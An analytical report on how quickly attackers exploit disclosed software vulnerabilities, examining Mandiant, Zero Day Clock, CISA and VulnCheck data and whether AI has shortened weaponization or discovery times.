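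The 2023 study is the most informative because it separates zero-days from n-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers exploited 97 of the study's 138 flaws before the patch and 41 only afterwards. Google Threat Intelligence Group also uses the public release of a patch to separate zero-days from n-days, so the Ivanti flaw would be an n-day by that standard.

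An average that goes below zero must include zero-days. If *p* is their share, *Z* their average delay (a negative number) and *N* the average delay of the n-days, then:

average = *p* × *Z* + (1 − *p*) × *N*

The average falls if attackers exploit patched flaws sooner, if zero-day attacks start further ahead of the patch, or if zero-days make up more of the total. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, the zero-day share rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023. Suppose that in both periods zero-days were exploited an average of 30 days before the patch and other flaws an average of 100 days after it. The larger zero-day share alone would then lower the overall average from about 19 days to 9. Mandiant's average fell by 27 days, so something else probably changed as well.

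Attackers did exploit the n-days sooner. CPO Magazine (2024) reports that they exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two of the 41 took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter of exploited flaws in earlier years. The study came out in October 2024, so even flaws from late 2023 had probably been public for more than six months. This is the best evidence in Mandiant's series that attackers became faster at exploiting public flaws, and the change is among the slower cases, where faster weaponization should be easiest to see.

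The published series doesn't isolate the time it takes to develop a working exploit. When a public exploit existed, attacks began after its release in 75% of cases, according to prog.world, so many attackers may only have become quicker to use other people's code.

The average of five days is weaker evidence. It leaves out 15 flaws with unusually long delays, and including them raises it to 47 days, above the previous study's 32. The fall from 32 to five is therefore meaningful only if Mandiant trimmed its earlier averages in the same way. The two averages for 2023 are also hard to reconcile. If the 47-day average covers all 138 flaws and the five-day average covers all but those 15, the 15 must have an average delay of about 390 days. But only two n-days took longer than six months, and no zero-day can have a positive delay. The shares of flaws exploited within a week or a month are safer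 to use than either average.

### What a negative average can mean

A negative delay means attackers exploited the flaw before a patch existed. They couldn't have worked back from the patch, so the delay doesn't measure how long weaponization took. It depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed and how quickly the vendor fixes the flaw. If investigators learn to trace attacks further back, the average becomes more negative even if attackers have changed nothing.

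The figure may still be too close to zero. Kutscher writes that intruders using one backdoor stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. In such cases, the evidence of the first break-in is gone before anyone looks for it.

The same average of −7 days can result from very different speeds of weaponization. If 70% of the exploited flaws are zero-days, as in 2023, and attackers take an average of 30 days to exploit a patched flaw, the zero-day attacks must start an average of about 23 days before the patch to produce −7. If attackers take only three days, that lead falls to about 11 days.

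Exploitation of the flaws Mandiant tracks routinely starts before the patch, as Kutscher infers from the negative average. But this was already true in 2021–22, when 62% of the flaws were zero-days and the average was 32 days, so the average falling below zero did not mark a shift.

A lower average also doesn't mean that there were more zero-days. Google counted 63 exploited zero-days in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025). The number fell by almost a quarter in 2024, the year Mandiant's average turned negative. Faster weaponization could still have helped lower the average, since it makes secret flaws easier to use, but we would need *p*, *Z* and *N* for each year to tell.

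### What the Zero Day Clock's median measures

The Zero Day Clock groups the flaws that CISA or VulnCheck lists as exploited by the year in their CVE identifier. It measures the time from publication to the first sign of exploitation, and any flaw with a delay of zero or less counts as a zero-day. The table gives its results as of May 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Year | Exploited flaws | Zero-days | Median delay | Share of the other flaws attacked by the median |
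|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 19% | 771 days | 38% |
| 2019 | 295 | 22% | 485 days | 36% |
| 2020 | 359 | 23% | 231 days | 35% |
| 2021 | 486 | 31% | 68 days | 28% |
| 2022 | 450 | 34% | 68 days | 24% |
| 2023 | 505 | 42% | 5.3 days | 14% |
| 2024 | 620 | 48% | 0.5 days | 4% |
| 2025 | 483 | 54% | 0 days | none |
| 2026 | 44 | 68% | 0 days | none |

In 2018, 19% of the flaws were zero-days, so the median is the day by which attackers had exploited another 31%, or 38% of the flaws that weren't zero-days. The 2024 median is the day by which they had exploited only 4% of that year's remaining flaws. Comparing the two medians therefore means comparing a fairly ordinary n-day from 2018 with one of the very fastest from 2024. From 2025 on, the median contains no information about n-days.

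The growing share of zero-days accounts for part of the fall. If attackers had exploited the n-days of 2023 at the same pace as those of 2022, and the delays were exponentially distributed, the median would still have dropped from 68 days to about 36. It actually dropped to 5.3 days, so the recorded delays for n-days also became shorter, although the 2022 flaws had an extra year in which long delays could be recorded.

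Much of the earlier fall may come from record-keeping. Jericho points out that almost nobody kept a list of exploited flaws in 2018. Many older detection rules covered a general kind of attack instead of one CVE identifier, so researchers had to match attacks to flaws long afterwards. CISA's catalogue opened about 1,220 days after a flaw published in mid-2018, 860 days after one from mid-2019, 490 days after one from mid-2020 and 125 days after one from mid-2021. A backlog of late entries can therefore produce a steep fall by itself. Zero Day Clock reduces this effect by using the dates of published exploit code for some flaws from before 2022, but those delays then end with a different event from the newer ones.

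The number of zero-days is also disputed. For 2024, Jericho found 320 on the website and 89 in the commercial database. Late CVE records may account for part of the difference, since the website starts its count from those records. The two databases also cover different flaws, so neither number is simply correct. But a gap this large matters because the median depends heavily on the share of zero-days.

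The figures also change between versions. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* quoted a median of 84 days for 2021, but the figure is now 68. An earlier Zero Day Clock method page includes the date a proof of concept was created on GitHub, a code-sharing site, among its exploit dates, while the current method excludes such dates. According to *Certifying Ghosts*, the overall direction is robust to such revisions, but the exact values below one day are not.

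The most recent values are the least reliable. In May, the website listed 44 exploited flaws for 2026, and *Certifying Ghosts* gives about 73 for 1 July. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days, so the website seems to have included roughly a third of the fast cases.

StackHawk (2026), a security company, reports that the website's mean for 2026, which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of delays, has since become negative. StackHawk concludes that most of the remaining flaws must have been attacked before disclosure, but a negative mean doesn't show this. If attackers exploit 25 flaws 60 days before disclosure and 75 flaws ten days after it, the trimmed mean is about −6 days, although three quarters of the attacks come after disclosure.

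The recorded median was already half a day for flaws from 2024, but an exponential curve through the medians supposedly doesn't reach one day until 2028. The curve accounts for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98), but this good fit comes mainly from the large values of the early years, which also have the worst records.

### A fall and a flat line from the same catalogue

*Certifying Ghosts* repeats the measurement with the European Union Vulnerability Database. The median time from publication to listing falls from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 days for 2022 and 5 days for 2023. Of the 1,632 flaws, 1,628 are also in CISA's catalogue, so the two lists are almost the same and the result adds little independent confirmation.

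Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue directly and found that the median time had not fallen. It was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share of each year's flaws that were in the catalogue by the day the CVE record appeared also showed no trend, ranging from 24% to 30%.

The two results differ because of flaws that CISA listed late. The EU figures include them, whereas Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws listed within 90 days of publication. They also required at least 104 days of follow-up, so every flaw had the full 90 days to qualify. If we keep the late listings, the median for 2022 is 24 days and the series falls, but the series is flat if we remove them from every year.

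Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The EU figures cover all the flaws in the catalogue so far, including the slow cases, which recent years haven't had time to accumulate. Lbath and colleagues compare the fast cases fairly from year to year. Short follow-up can't explain the whole difference, since the flaws from 2023 had been public for at least two and a half years when *Certifying Ghosts* collected its data. CISA seems to have listed fewer of them late. Attackers may have turned to older flaws less often, or CISA may have finished adding the new catalogue's backlog.

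The flat series can also hide a speed-up among slower attacks, because it counts only flaws exploited within 90 days. Suppose AI allows attackers to exploit a flaw after 60 days instead of 200. The flaw would previously have been excluded, but now it counts with a delay of 60 days, which pushes the median up. To rule out such a speed-up when the median is flat, we also need to know how many flaws are attacked within the limit.

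Rapid7's median also measures time to the CISA listing, but it covers only newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. Its drop from 8.5 days to 5 is hardly larger than the normal variation between 2 and 5 days that Lbath and colleagues found. Rapid7 also reported that the number of these flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. That increase would matter much more than the drop in the median if it reflected what attackers did, but VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days, which covers every severity, didn't rise between those years. The doubling may therefore partly reflect which flaws Rapid7 included.

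### VulnCheck's shares and counts

For 2025, VulnCheck reports that attackers had used 28.93% of exploited flaws by publication day. The Zero Day Clock, a website that uses VulnCheck's data, reports 54%. The two may still agree on the number of zero-days. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, so it added about 450 in the second half of 2025. If it added a similar number in the first half, the year's total was about 900, and 28.93% of that is about 260. The Zero Day Clock's figure is 54% of 483 flaws, which is also about 260.

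VulnCheck and the website divide by different totals. VulnCheck uses all the flaws whose exploitation came to light in 2025, including old ones. The website uses the flaws with a 2025 identifier that attackers are known to have exploited so far. The website's total will grow as attackers exploit more of the 2025 flaws, so the 54% will probably shrink.

VulnCheck's count of early exploitation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any total. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 and 194 in VulnCheck's comparison periods from 2024 and 2025. Nearly every flaw had a full 31 days of follow-up, so incomplete follow-up can't have lowered the 2026 count by much.

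This count still mixes zero-days and n-days, but we can separate them roughly. In the first half of 2026, 23.43% of 495 flaws, or about 116, were zero-days, which leaves about 84 n-days that attackers exploited within a month of publication. The same subtraction for half of 2025 gives about 130 zero-days and 64 such n-days. If these estimates are right, attackers exploited about 20 more public flaws within a month of publication, but the combined count obscured this increase because zero-days fell.

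We would expect such a rise if weaponization had become faster, but it is small enough to be chance, and the estimate combines a rounded count with a yearly percentage. Attackers also had more new flaws to choose from, because the number of published flaws grew by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Separate published counts of zero-days and early n-days would settle whether the rise is real.

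The catalogue's make-up has also changed. Software for managing websites accounted for a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, more than in the past. VulnCheck links much of the increase since 2024 to WordPress, the most common such system, because security companies began assigning many more CVE identifiers to its plugins. One of these companies, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, while CISA was first for 19. VulnCheck also saw attackers use 61 of the flaws against real, vulnerable computers that it runs as decoys, and only 12 of these flaws were in CISA's catalogue. A series based on CISA's listings could therefore miss a large change in attacks on ordinary websites.

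### The falls and the arrival of AI

Most of the drop on the Zero Day Clock came too early to be due to AI, though Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* credits AI with it. The median had already fallen from 771 days to 68 for flaws from 2021, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. Mandiant's average has fallen by 70 days, from 63 to −7, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023.

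AI systems could do little of the work at that point. *Certifying Ghosts* lists PentestGPT, a 2023 system that used a language model to guide security tests, but no result on exploiting known flaws until April 2024. Researchers then reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 had exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. Later that year, Google reported the first zero-days that its AI agent Big Sleep had found in real software. Lbath and colleagues find that agents could not discover and confirm flaws without human help until mid-2025.

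The dates rule out AI as the cause of the fall in Mandiant's figure from 63 days to 32. *Certifying Ghosts* likewise does not attribute the decline before 2023 to AI agents. AI could have contributed slightly to the later fall from 32 days to five, since someone writing exploits in 2023 could have asked a chatbot for help with parts of the work.

Attackers have also sped up their operations by dividing the work better. Kutscher describes how one criminal group often breaks into a network and then passes the access to another. The median time until the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI, although attackers were already using it for some tasks.

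We can learn little from the early timing of the falls about what AI has done since. By 2024, the Zero Day Clock's median was already too low to fall much further, and Mandiant's average had come to depend mainly on zero-days, so neither could have clearly shown a shift from weaponizing patches in weeks to doing so in hours. The flat series are more useful for this period because they treat flaws from before and after capable agents arrived in the same way. They rule out a large increase in very early attacks among the flaws that VulnCheck and CISA record, but not a speed-up among attacks that used to take several months.

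The delay between disclosure and public exploit code is the most direct measure of weaponization, because it doesn't depend on anyone attacking a target. For 2020 to 2025, Lbath and colleagues put the median at one to two days after the CVE record, which fits the two days that Householder and colleagues found in 2020. In 2026 it rose to five days. The median can rise even if writing an exploit takes no longer than before. If AI makes exploits easy enough to write that people produce them for obscure flaws they would once have ignored, many of the additional exploits will appear late and raise the median. An increase in the number of flaws with a public exploit would support this explanation.

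## Comparing types of vulnerability to find the slow stage

Many things besides AI affect the median delay across all exploited flaws. CISA opened its catalogue in 2021, criminal groups learned to divide their work, and the number of CVE records grew. Most of these changes affected every kind of flaw. However, some flaws take an expert weeks to exploit, while others take almost anyone a few minutes. If AI has made exploits easier to write, delays should have shrunk mainly for the difficult kinds. Comparing them with the easy kinds over the same years removes the effects of changes that influenced both equally.

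### Which flaws are costly to exploit

The US non-profit MITRE maintains the standard list of flaw types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Most CVE records name a type from this list. A vulnerability class is a group of types with the same kind of cause.

Memory corruption occurs in programs written in languages such as C, which leave memory management to the programmer. A mistake can let outside input overwrite neighbouring data, or make the program use memory it has already released. The first visible result is often a crash. To gain control, an attacker has to make the effects of the corruption predictable and get past the protections built into browsers and operating systems. In a browser, the attacker often needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

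An injection flaw makes a program treat a visitor's input as a command, so the input that reveals the flaw is often most of the exploit. Path traversal lets a visitor request files outside the folder they are meant to see. When authentication is missing, the program never checks who is making a request, so the attacker has little to write. A race condition appears only when two operations happen in the wrong order. *Examining Exploitability Risk of Vulnerabilities* (Roumani and Nwankpa, 2020) uses race conditions as its example of a flaw that is complex to exploit, because the attacker must get the timing exactly right.

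| Class | Work to find | Work to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption in browsers and kernels | Low for AI, since a crash confirms the flaw | High |
| Injection | Low, since scanners have long found it | Usually low |
| Path traversal | Usually low | Usually low |
| Missing authentication | Higher, since the finder must know who should have access | Very low |
| Race conditions | High | High |

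The column on finding flaws largely follows Mosk, who separates those that an automatic test can confirm from those that can't be recognized without understanding how the software should behave.

How hard a type of vulnerability is to exploit also depends on the target. *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a presentation of research on zero-day exploits, reports that protections introduced around 2007 changed which kind of memory flaw people exploited. A memory flaw in a device without such protections can still be easy to exploit.

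Even costly exploits seldom take many months. Ablon found that over 70% of the exploits studied took 31 days or less to develop.

### What each explanation predicts

The lag from disclosure to first attack is roughly W + O + C, where W is the time to weaponize the vulnerability, O is the time spent on operations up to the first attack, and C is the wait until an attacker takes an interest. Suppose W is 30 days for memory corruption and one day for injection, and O + C is 20 days for both. The lags are then 50 and 21 days. The table shows how they change if AI cuts W by 90%, or if it instead halves O + C.

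| | Memory corruption | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 days | 21 days |
| Weaponization takes 90% less time | 23 days (−54%) | 20.1 days (−4%) |
| Operations and waiting take half the time | 40 days (−20%) | 11 days (−48%) |

Faster weaponization shortens the lag mostly for memory corruption. Faster operations save ten days in both classes, which is a larger percentage for injection because its lag is shorter. An analyst who looks only at percentages could wrongly conclude that AI had helped most with exploiting the easy flaws, even though it had not sped up exploit writing. Calculating the change both in days and as a percentage helps avoid this mistake.

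The three explanations of what AI has changed lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Delay after disclosure, costly classes | Delay after disclosure, cheap classes | Disclosures and zero-day attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization was the constraint and AI relaxed it | Falls most | Changes little | Zero-day attacks may rise in costly classes, because secret flaws cost less to use |
| Discovery was the constraint and AI relaxed it | Changes little | Changes little | Both rise most where AI finds flaws easily, unless defenders find them first |
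| Operations still limit attacks | No clear change in attack dates, though public exploits may appear sooner | No clear change | Disclosures may rise, zero-day attacks do not |

Zero-day counts for memory corruption flaws are a poor way to tell faster discovery from faster weaponization, because AI finds these flaws easily and they are also hard to exploit. A rise in zero-day attacks on browsers could come from either. Missing authentication flaws are more useful because they need almost no weaponization, so a rise in zero-day attacks that use them would point to faster discovery. Race conditions are hard to find and hard to exploit. If the time from disclosure to exploit fell for them but zero-day attacks remained rare, that would suggest that AI had made them easier to exploit but not much easier to find.

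### Classes with more exploits, and classes with faster ones

The closest published measurement of exploit timing by vulnerability class covers 2007 to 2016. Roumani and Nwankpa matched flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database with entries in Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. They removed 3,257 flaws whose exploits were older than the vulnerability record, which left 53,752 flaws, 9,198 of them with an exploit. They analyzed these with a Cox model, a form of survival analysis.

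The model estimates a hazard ratio for each class. The hazard is the rate at which exploits appear among flaws that don't have one yet, and the ratio is a class's hazard divided by the hazard for buffer errors, a common kind of memory corruption. A class with a ratio of 0.5 has half the buffer-error rate every day. If a share *F* of buffer errors has an exploit by some date, the share for a class with ratio *r* is 1 − (1 − *F*)^*r*. The last column applies this formula with an invented *F* of 20%.

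| Type of flaw | Hazard ratio | Share with a public exploit if buffer errors reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 1.39 | 27% |
| Buffer errors | 1 | 20% |
| SQL injection (database commands) | 0.73 | 15% |
| Numeric errors | 0.55 | 12% |
| Access control | 0.48 | 10% |
| Cross-site scripting (scripts injected into web pages) | 0.20 | 4% |

These ratios show large differences in how often someone publishes an exploit, but the study's model leaves little room for differences in how soon. The model assumes that each ratio stays the same over time, and Roumani and Nwankpa checked that their data were compatible with this. A class with a ratio of 0.2 therefore has about a fifth as many exploits as the buffer error class, both after three days and after 300. The exploits it does get arrive only slightly later than those for buffer errors.

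Buffer errors also rank surprisingly high. Roumani and Nwankpa conclude that injection flaws carry the greatest risk, but of the three injection types only code injection ranks above buffer errors. Buffer errors thus attracted more public exploits than most of the classes that take less work to exploit. *Memory Error Detection in Security Testing* (2021) found the same tendency in a set of C and C++ projects, where memory flaws were more likely than other flaws to have a public exploit script.

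One likely reason is that the archive also accepts proofs of concept. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) found in *Expected Exploitability* that a proof of concept is a poor predictor of a functional exploit. The published code for a memory corruption flaw may only cause a crash, while the code for an injection flaw may already do everything an attacker wants. The delay before an Exploit-DB entry can therefore leave out most of the weaponization for memory corruption but include nearly all of it for injection. If AI made turning a crash into control ten times faster, this delay might not change.

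Suciu and colleagues instead tried to collect evidence of functional exploits from commercial attack tools, severity databases and reports of real attacks. They found it for 32,093 flaws but could date only 3,119 of the exploits, about a tenth. Their sources also covered the types of flaw unevenly. They tested twelve sources against eight features (six types of flaw and two operating systems), and for every source, at least four of the features affected how likely an exploit was to appear in it. Adding a source can therefore make exploits for one type of flaw seem to have increased.

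Householder and colleagues likewise found that some weakness types were much more likely than others to have public exploit code. *The Secret Life of CVEs* reports that 75% of flaws had an exploit within 28 days, though this must count only flaws that eventually got one. The 28-day figure is a useful baseline for the slower exploits.

### Ratings of difficulty as a substitute for class

A flaw's class is a rough guide to how hard it is to exploit, so an analyst might prefer a rating of each flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score, rates how complex an attack is and whether it requires a user to do something, such as open a file. In *The Effect of Common Vulnerability Scoring System Metrics on Vulnerability Exploit Delay*, Feutrill, Ranathunga and colleagues grouped flaws by these ratings and measured the time to a public exploit or proof of concept.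 The median was 47 days overall, but seven days for low-complexity flaws that required user action.

The way the study converted old scores may explain why easier flaws appear to get exploits faster. The rating for user action did not exist before 2015, so Feutrill and colleagues derived it for older flaws from the complexity rating. Their rule gave every older flaw of low complexity the value "no user action". The seven-day group can therefore contain only flaws scored under the newer system, and newer flaws generally had short delays. The median delay in the study fell from 296 days for flaws from 2005 to six days for those from 2018.

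Part of that fall is an artefact of the exploit data ending on 9 July 2018, which left less time to track later vulnerabilities. Any remaining decline happened before language models could have helped.

Microsoft publishes a more direct forecast, the Exploitability Index. Since 2008, its experts have used the index's four values to rate how likely flaws in its products are to be exploited. Suciu and colleagues tested the index on 1,100 flaws. They treated every rating above a cutoff as a prediction that a functional exploit would appear within a year, and tried each value as the cutoff. Precision, the share of these predictions that came true, never exceeded 0.45. It also never exceeded 0.45 for Red Hat's severity ratings, tested on 3,030 flaws, and reached only 0.19 for the exploitability part of the newer CVSS score.

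More than half of the flaws that Microsoft's experts flagged thus had no known functional exploit within a year. Some of these may have had secret exploits, and exploit writers may have ignored others that were exploitable. Suciu and colleagues emphasise that it is hard to prove a flaw unexploitable, because that requires ruling out every possible way of using it. The index is therefore too unreliable to measure how hard an individual flaw is to exploit.

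Microsoft's expert ratings could still help test what AI has changed, because the experts make them before they know which flaws will be exploited. If AI has made weaponization easier, a larger share of the flaws rated unlikely to be exploited should get working exploits. An analyst could track that share by year of disclosure, following each year's flaws for the same length of time. The result would mean little if the experts had begun to account for AI in their ratings.

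Suciu and colleagues found a better clue in the proof of concept, because a flaw that takes complicated code to trigger will probably need a complicated exploit. Their model combined measures of this code with technical write-ups and predicted functional exploits with 86% precision one month after disclosure, compared with 49% for existing measures. Sorting flaws by the complexity of their proofs of concept would separate easy memory flaws from hard ones, which class labels can't do. But this method works only for flaws with public proof-of-concept code, and code written with AI may be longer or tidier for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

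### Recent data by class

Studies of real attacks mostly report how often each type of flaw is exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* covers the 182 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue between June 2024 and June 2025, and ranks their types by a score that combines frequency and severity. Operating-system command injection came first, followed by two kinds of memory corruption. Missing authentication was fourth, although it was only 21st in MITRE's ranking of all published flaws. Cross-site scripting was first in that general ranking but tenth among exploited flaws.

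Attackers evidently favour flaws that give them control with little work, but they also use ones that take more work. The ranking doesn't show how soon they used either kind. VulnCheck has calculated the share of flaws of each type that attackers exploited, but that doesn't measure the delay either.

The mix of classes changes from year to year. In MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses*, a form of memory corruption ranked first with 18 flaws, and command injection ranked third with six. If attackers exploit command injection sooner than memory corruption, a shift towards command injection would lower the overall median delay even if the delay for each class stayed the same. This is another reason to calculate the delay for each class separately.

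Changes in detection may also affect some classes of vulnerability more than others. MITRE notes that security products may miss attacks that exploit missing permission checks unless someone has trained them for that application. The way attack dates are recorded also differs by class. Most first-hand attack dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data come from honeypots, which can record an attack on a web server, but a browser exploit usually needs a person to visit a malicious page. The recorded date for a browser flaw will therefore more often be a catalogue listing, which adds a reporting delay to a class that already takes longer to exploit. Measuring from the patch date doesn't solve this, and it would leave out nearly all injection flaws in small web applications, because 532 of the 590 patch dates come from Red Hat and Microsoft.

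For 2026, the data on each class of vulnerability are better for disclosures than for the time from disclosure to working exploit. Lbath and colleagues found that disclosures rose in every class, and Mosk found the same at firms with early access to Mythos Preview. If AI discovery caused the rise, it has not been limited to flaws that a crash can confirm.

Flaws that people publicly credit to AI are much more concentrated in memory corruption. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), an analysis for the security company Securin, compared about 185 such flaws with 40,323 flaws from 2026, including 1,654 with a public exploit. The article gives two conflicting sets of percentages, but both show this pattern. Memory corruption makes up 50% or 58% of the AI-credited group, 18% or 19% of all flaws and about 10% of those with a public exploit.

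By either set, memory flaws get public exploits about half as often as the average flaw. Between 2007 and 2016, buffer errors got public exploits more often than most types. This doesn't prove that the pattern has reversed, because the two studies use different sources and definitions. A surge of memory flaws that vendors found in their own code could also have lowered the recent rate. But these figures show no sign that AI has made public exploits for memory flaws especially common.

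Verma also argues that AI-found flaws are exploited faster. The article cites several that had public exploits within one to eight days, but it gives no median for AI-found flaws or for comparable ones. It reports that 15.6% of the AI-found flaws had a public exploit, compared with 4.1% of all 2026 flaws. People may credit AI most readily for flaws in well-known software, which exploit writers prefer anyway, and this could explain some of the difference.

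None of these works compares how the delays for memory corruption and injection have changed since capable models arrived, which would test weaponization directly. The studies that time exploits by class or difficulty are too old to show this, and Lbath and colleagues report delays for all classes together.

### An invented difference-in-differences example

Suppose someone did publish such a series. In this invented example, the median delay from disclosure to attack changes as follows:

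| Class | Before AI | After AI | Days saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 120 days | 40 days | 80 | 3 times |
| Injection | 10 days | 8 days | 2 | 1.25 times |

Memory corruption sped up 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 times more than injection. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. With delays, it is convenient to subtract logarithms:

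(ln 40 − ln 120) − (ln 8 − ln 10) = −0.88, and e^0.88 ≈ 2.4

The change in delay for injection vulnerabilities gives an estimate of how the delay for memory corruption would have changed if weaponization had not become easier. The injection delay fell by 20%, and the same drop would have taken memory corruption from 120 days to 96. Its delay actually fell to 40 days, which is again shorter by a factor of 2.4 (96 / 40).

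This reasoning assumes that, without AI, the two delays would have changed by the same percentage. An analyst can check this on data from before AI could write exploits. If the delay for memory corruption was already falling faster than the delay for injection between 2018 and 2021, further narrowing of the gap after 2024 may just continue that trend.

With small samples, chance alone could explain the factor of 2.4. If delays are exponentially distributed and each of the four medians comes from 30 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, which includes 1, or no difference. With 100 flaws per median, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.2. The leading type in MITRE's 2024 list had 18 flaws, so a single year of CISA's catalogue is too small to compare narrow types.

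Faster development alone could hardly explain a fall of 80 days for a typical flaw, because most exploits in Ablon's data took no more than 31 days to develop. Much of the fall would have to come from a shorter wait before development began. AI could have shortened that wait too, if exploit developers had previously put off work on memory flaws because they lacked capacity. But attackers could also have become interested in these flaws sooner for other reasons.

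### Other causes of the same pattern

A short minimum delay can create this difference by itself. Suppose each delay includes seven days that AI can't shorten, for example because attackers need time to choose targets and investigators need time to notice the attack. That leaves 113 days of other work for memory corruption and three days for injection. If AI cuts this work by 71% in both classes, the delays fall to 40 days and 7.9 days, almost the same as in the example. AI has sped up the work equally in both classes, so the factor of 2.4 comes entirely from the fixed seven days.

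The pattern would still be evidence that AI had shortened some part of the work, but it wouldn't show that AI is better at exploiting memory corruption than injection. The floor is probably common in real data. Suciu and colleagues found that 71% of flaws had a proof of concept on the day of disclosure, which must mean 71% of those with any public proof of concept. The delay for these flaws can't fall further unless the code appears before the disclosure.

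A shift in targets can have the same effect even if attackers get no faster. Edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, sit between an organisation's network and the internet, so attackers can reach them without waiting for an employee to open a file. Suppose that attacks on memory flaws in these devices have a median delay of 10 days, attacks on other memory flaws have a median delay of 300 days, and both delays are exponentially distributed. If edge devices account for 34% of the exploited memory flaws, the median for the whole class is 120 days. If their share rises to 48%, the median falls to 40 days. The change in targets produces the entire apparent threefold speed-up, because the delays for each kind of target stay the same.

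The time from publication to attack can differ greatly between products. In Mosk's data, the median exploited flaw in products from large US firms with early access to Mythos Preview showed the first evidence of an attack on the day it was published. For Chinese firms, the median was 175 days after publication. The type of vulnerability hardly explains the gap, since memory flaws made up 33% of the US firms' vulnerabilities and 41% of the Chinese firms' before the model's launch. The exploited Chinese flaws were mostly in routers and cameras, which Mosk says attackers use to build large networks of infected devices. If attackers shifted towards such devices, the recorded delay would lengthen, while a shift towards corporate gateways might shorten it. Analysts therefore need to know which devices attackers turned to.

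Public exploit code is harder to account for. If researchers begin to publish working exploits for memory flaws more often, attackers can copy them instead of doing the slow work of writing their own. Copying saves little time for injection flaws, whose exploits already took little work to write, so the delay falls mainly for memory corruption, as in the example. Published code can also lead to more attacks, which makes it more likely that someone detects one early. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that, among exploited flaws from 2017 to 2020, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without. The code may not have caused the whole difference, because attackers may also prefer the flaws that researchers find worth publishing.

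Whether this would count as faster weaponization depends on who wrote the exploits. Researchers may publish more of them because AI helps with the work, in which case AI has relaxed the constraint, but not through attackers' own use of it. They may also publish more because of a new competition or a change in a company's policy. An analyst can separate flaws that had public exploit code before the first attack from those that didn't. If the delay for memory corruption flaws falls only in the group with public code, attackers have probably become quicker to copy exploits or have more of them to copy. A fall in the group without public code would be better evidence that attackers are writing exploits faster.

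A convincing comparison would also use the same products and the same kind of exploitation date throughout. For instance, it could track memory corruption and command injection flaws in the same vendors' gateways, count only attacks that investigators or honeypots dated directly, and use a survival curve to include flaws that nobody attacked. This would remove most of the effect of shifting targets and much of the difference in detection. But each group would contain few flaws, so an analyst would probably have to combine several years and vendors to tell a real speed-up from chance.

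## Measuring how much AI speeds up discovery

The delay between disclosure and exploit is almost no use for measuring the speed of discovery, because someone has already found the flaw by the time it is disclosed. Negative delays, where attacks begin before disclosure, don't help either, because they measure how long the attacks went unnoticed rather than how long it took to find the flaw.

Researchers therefore have to judge discovery by what it produces. Each of the available measures can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with better search:

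| Measure | Effect of faster discovery | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures per month | Rise | More people searching, release of a backlog, readier assignment of CVE identifiers |
| Age of the flaws found | More old flaws, even in well-searched code | First search of neglected code |
| Who finds them | More newcomers if AI replaces expertise | Higher rewards, new habits in crediting finders |
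| Cost per confirmed finding | Fall | Easier targets |
| Two parties finding the same flaw | More often | Leaks, or everyone searching the same popular code |

### The growth in CVE records

Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, so the new flaws weren't mostly trivial.

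Only 2,290 of the 2026 records name an AI system as finder, compared with 268 a year earlier. Those records account for about 4% of the growth. The true share must be higher, because 57% of the 2026 records name no finder and some people who used AI may credit only themselves. But records that credit AI stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% of the total in every quarter of 2026, so they grew no faster than the rest. If AI caused most of the growth during the year, finders must have become less likely to mention it.

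Two thirds of the increase came from six organisations that issue CVE records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. GitHub and VulnCheck issue records for other people's software, so a change in their procedures could raise the total even if vulnerabilities were being discovered at the same rate. However, about two thirds of the largest issuers published more records, which no single change of procedure would explain.

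Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software, whereas that number had grown by a factor of at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. Third-party issuers, such as bug bounty programmes, published only 1.6 times as many records. Lbath and colleagues conclude that code owners have gained the most so far from using AI to find vulnerabilities.

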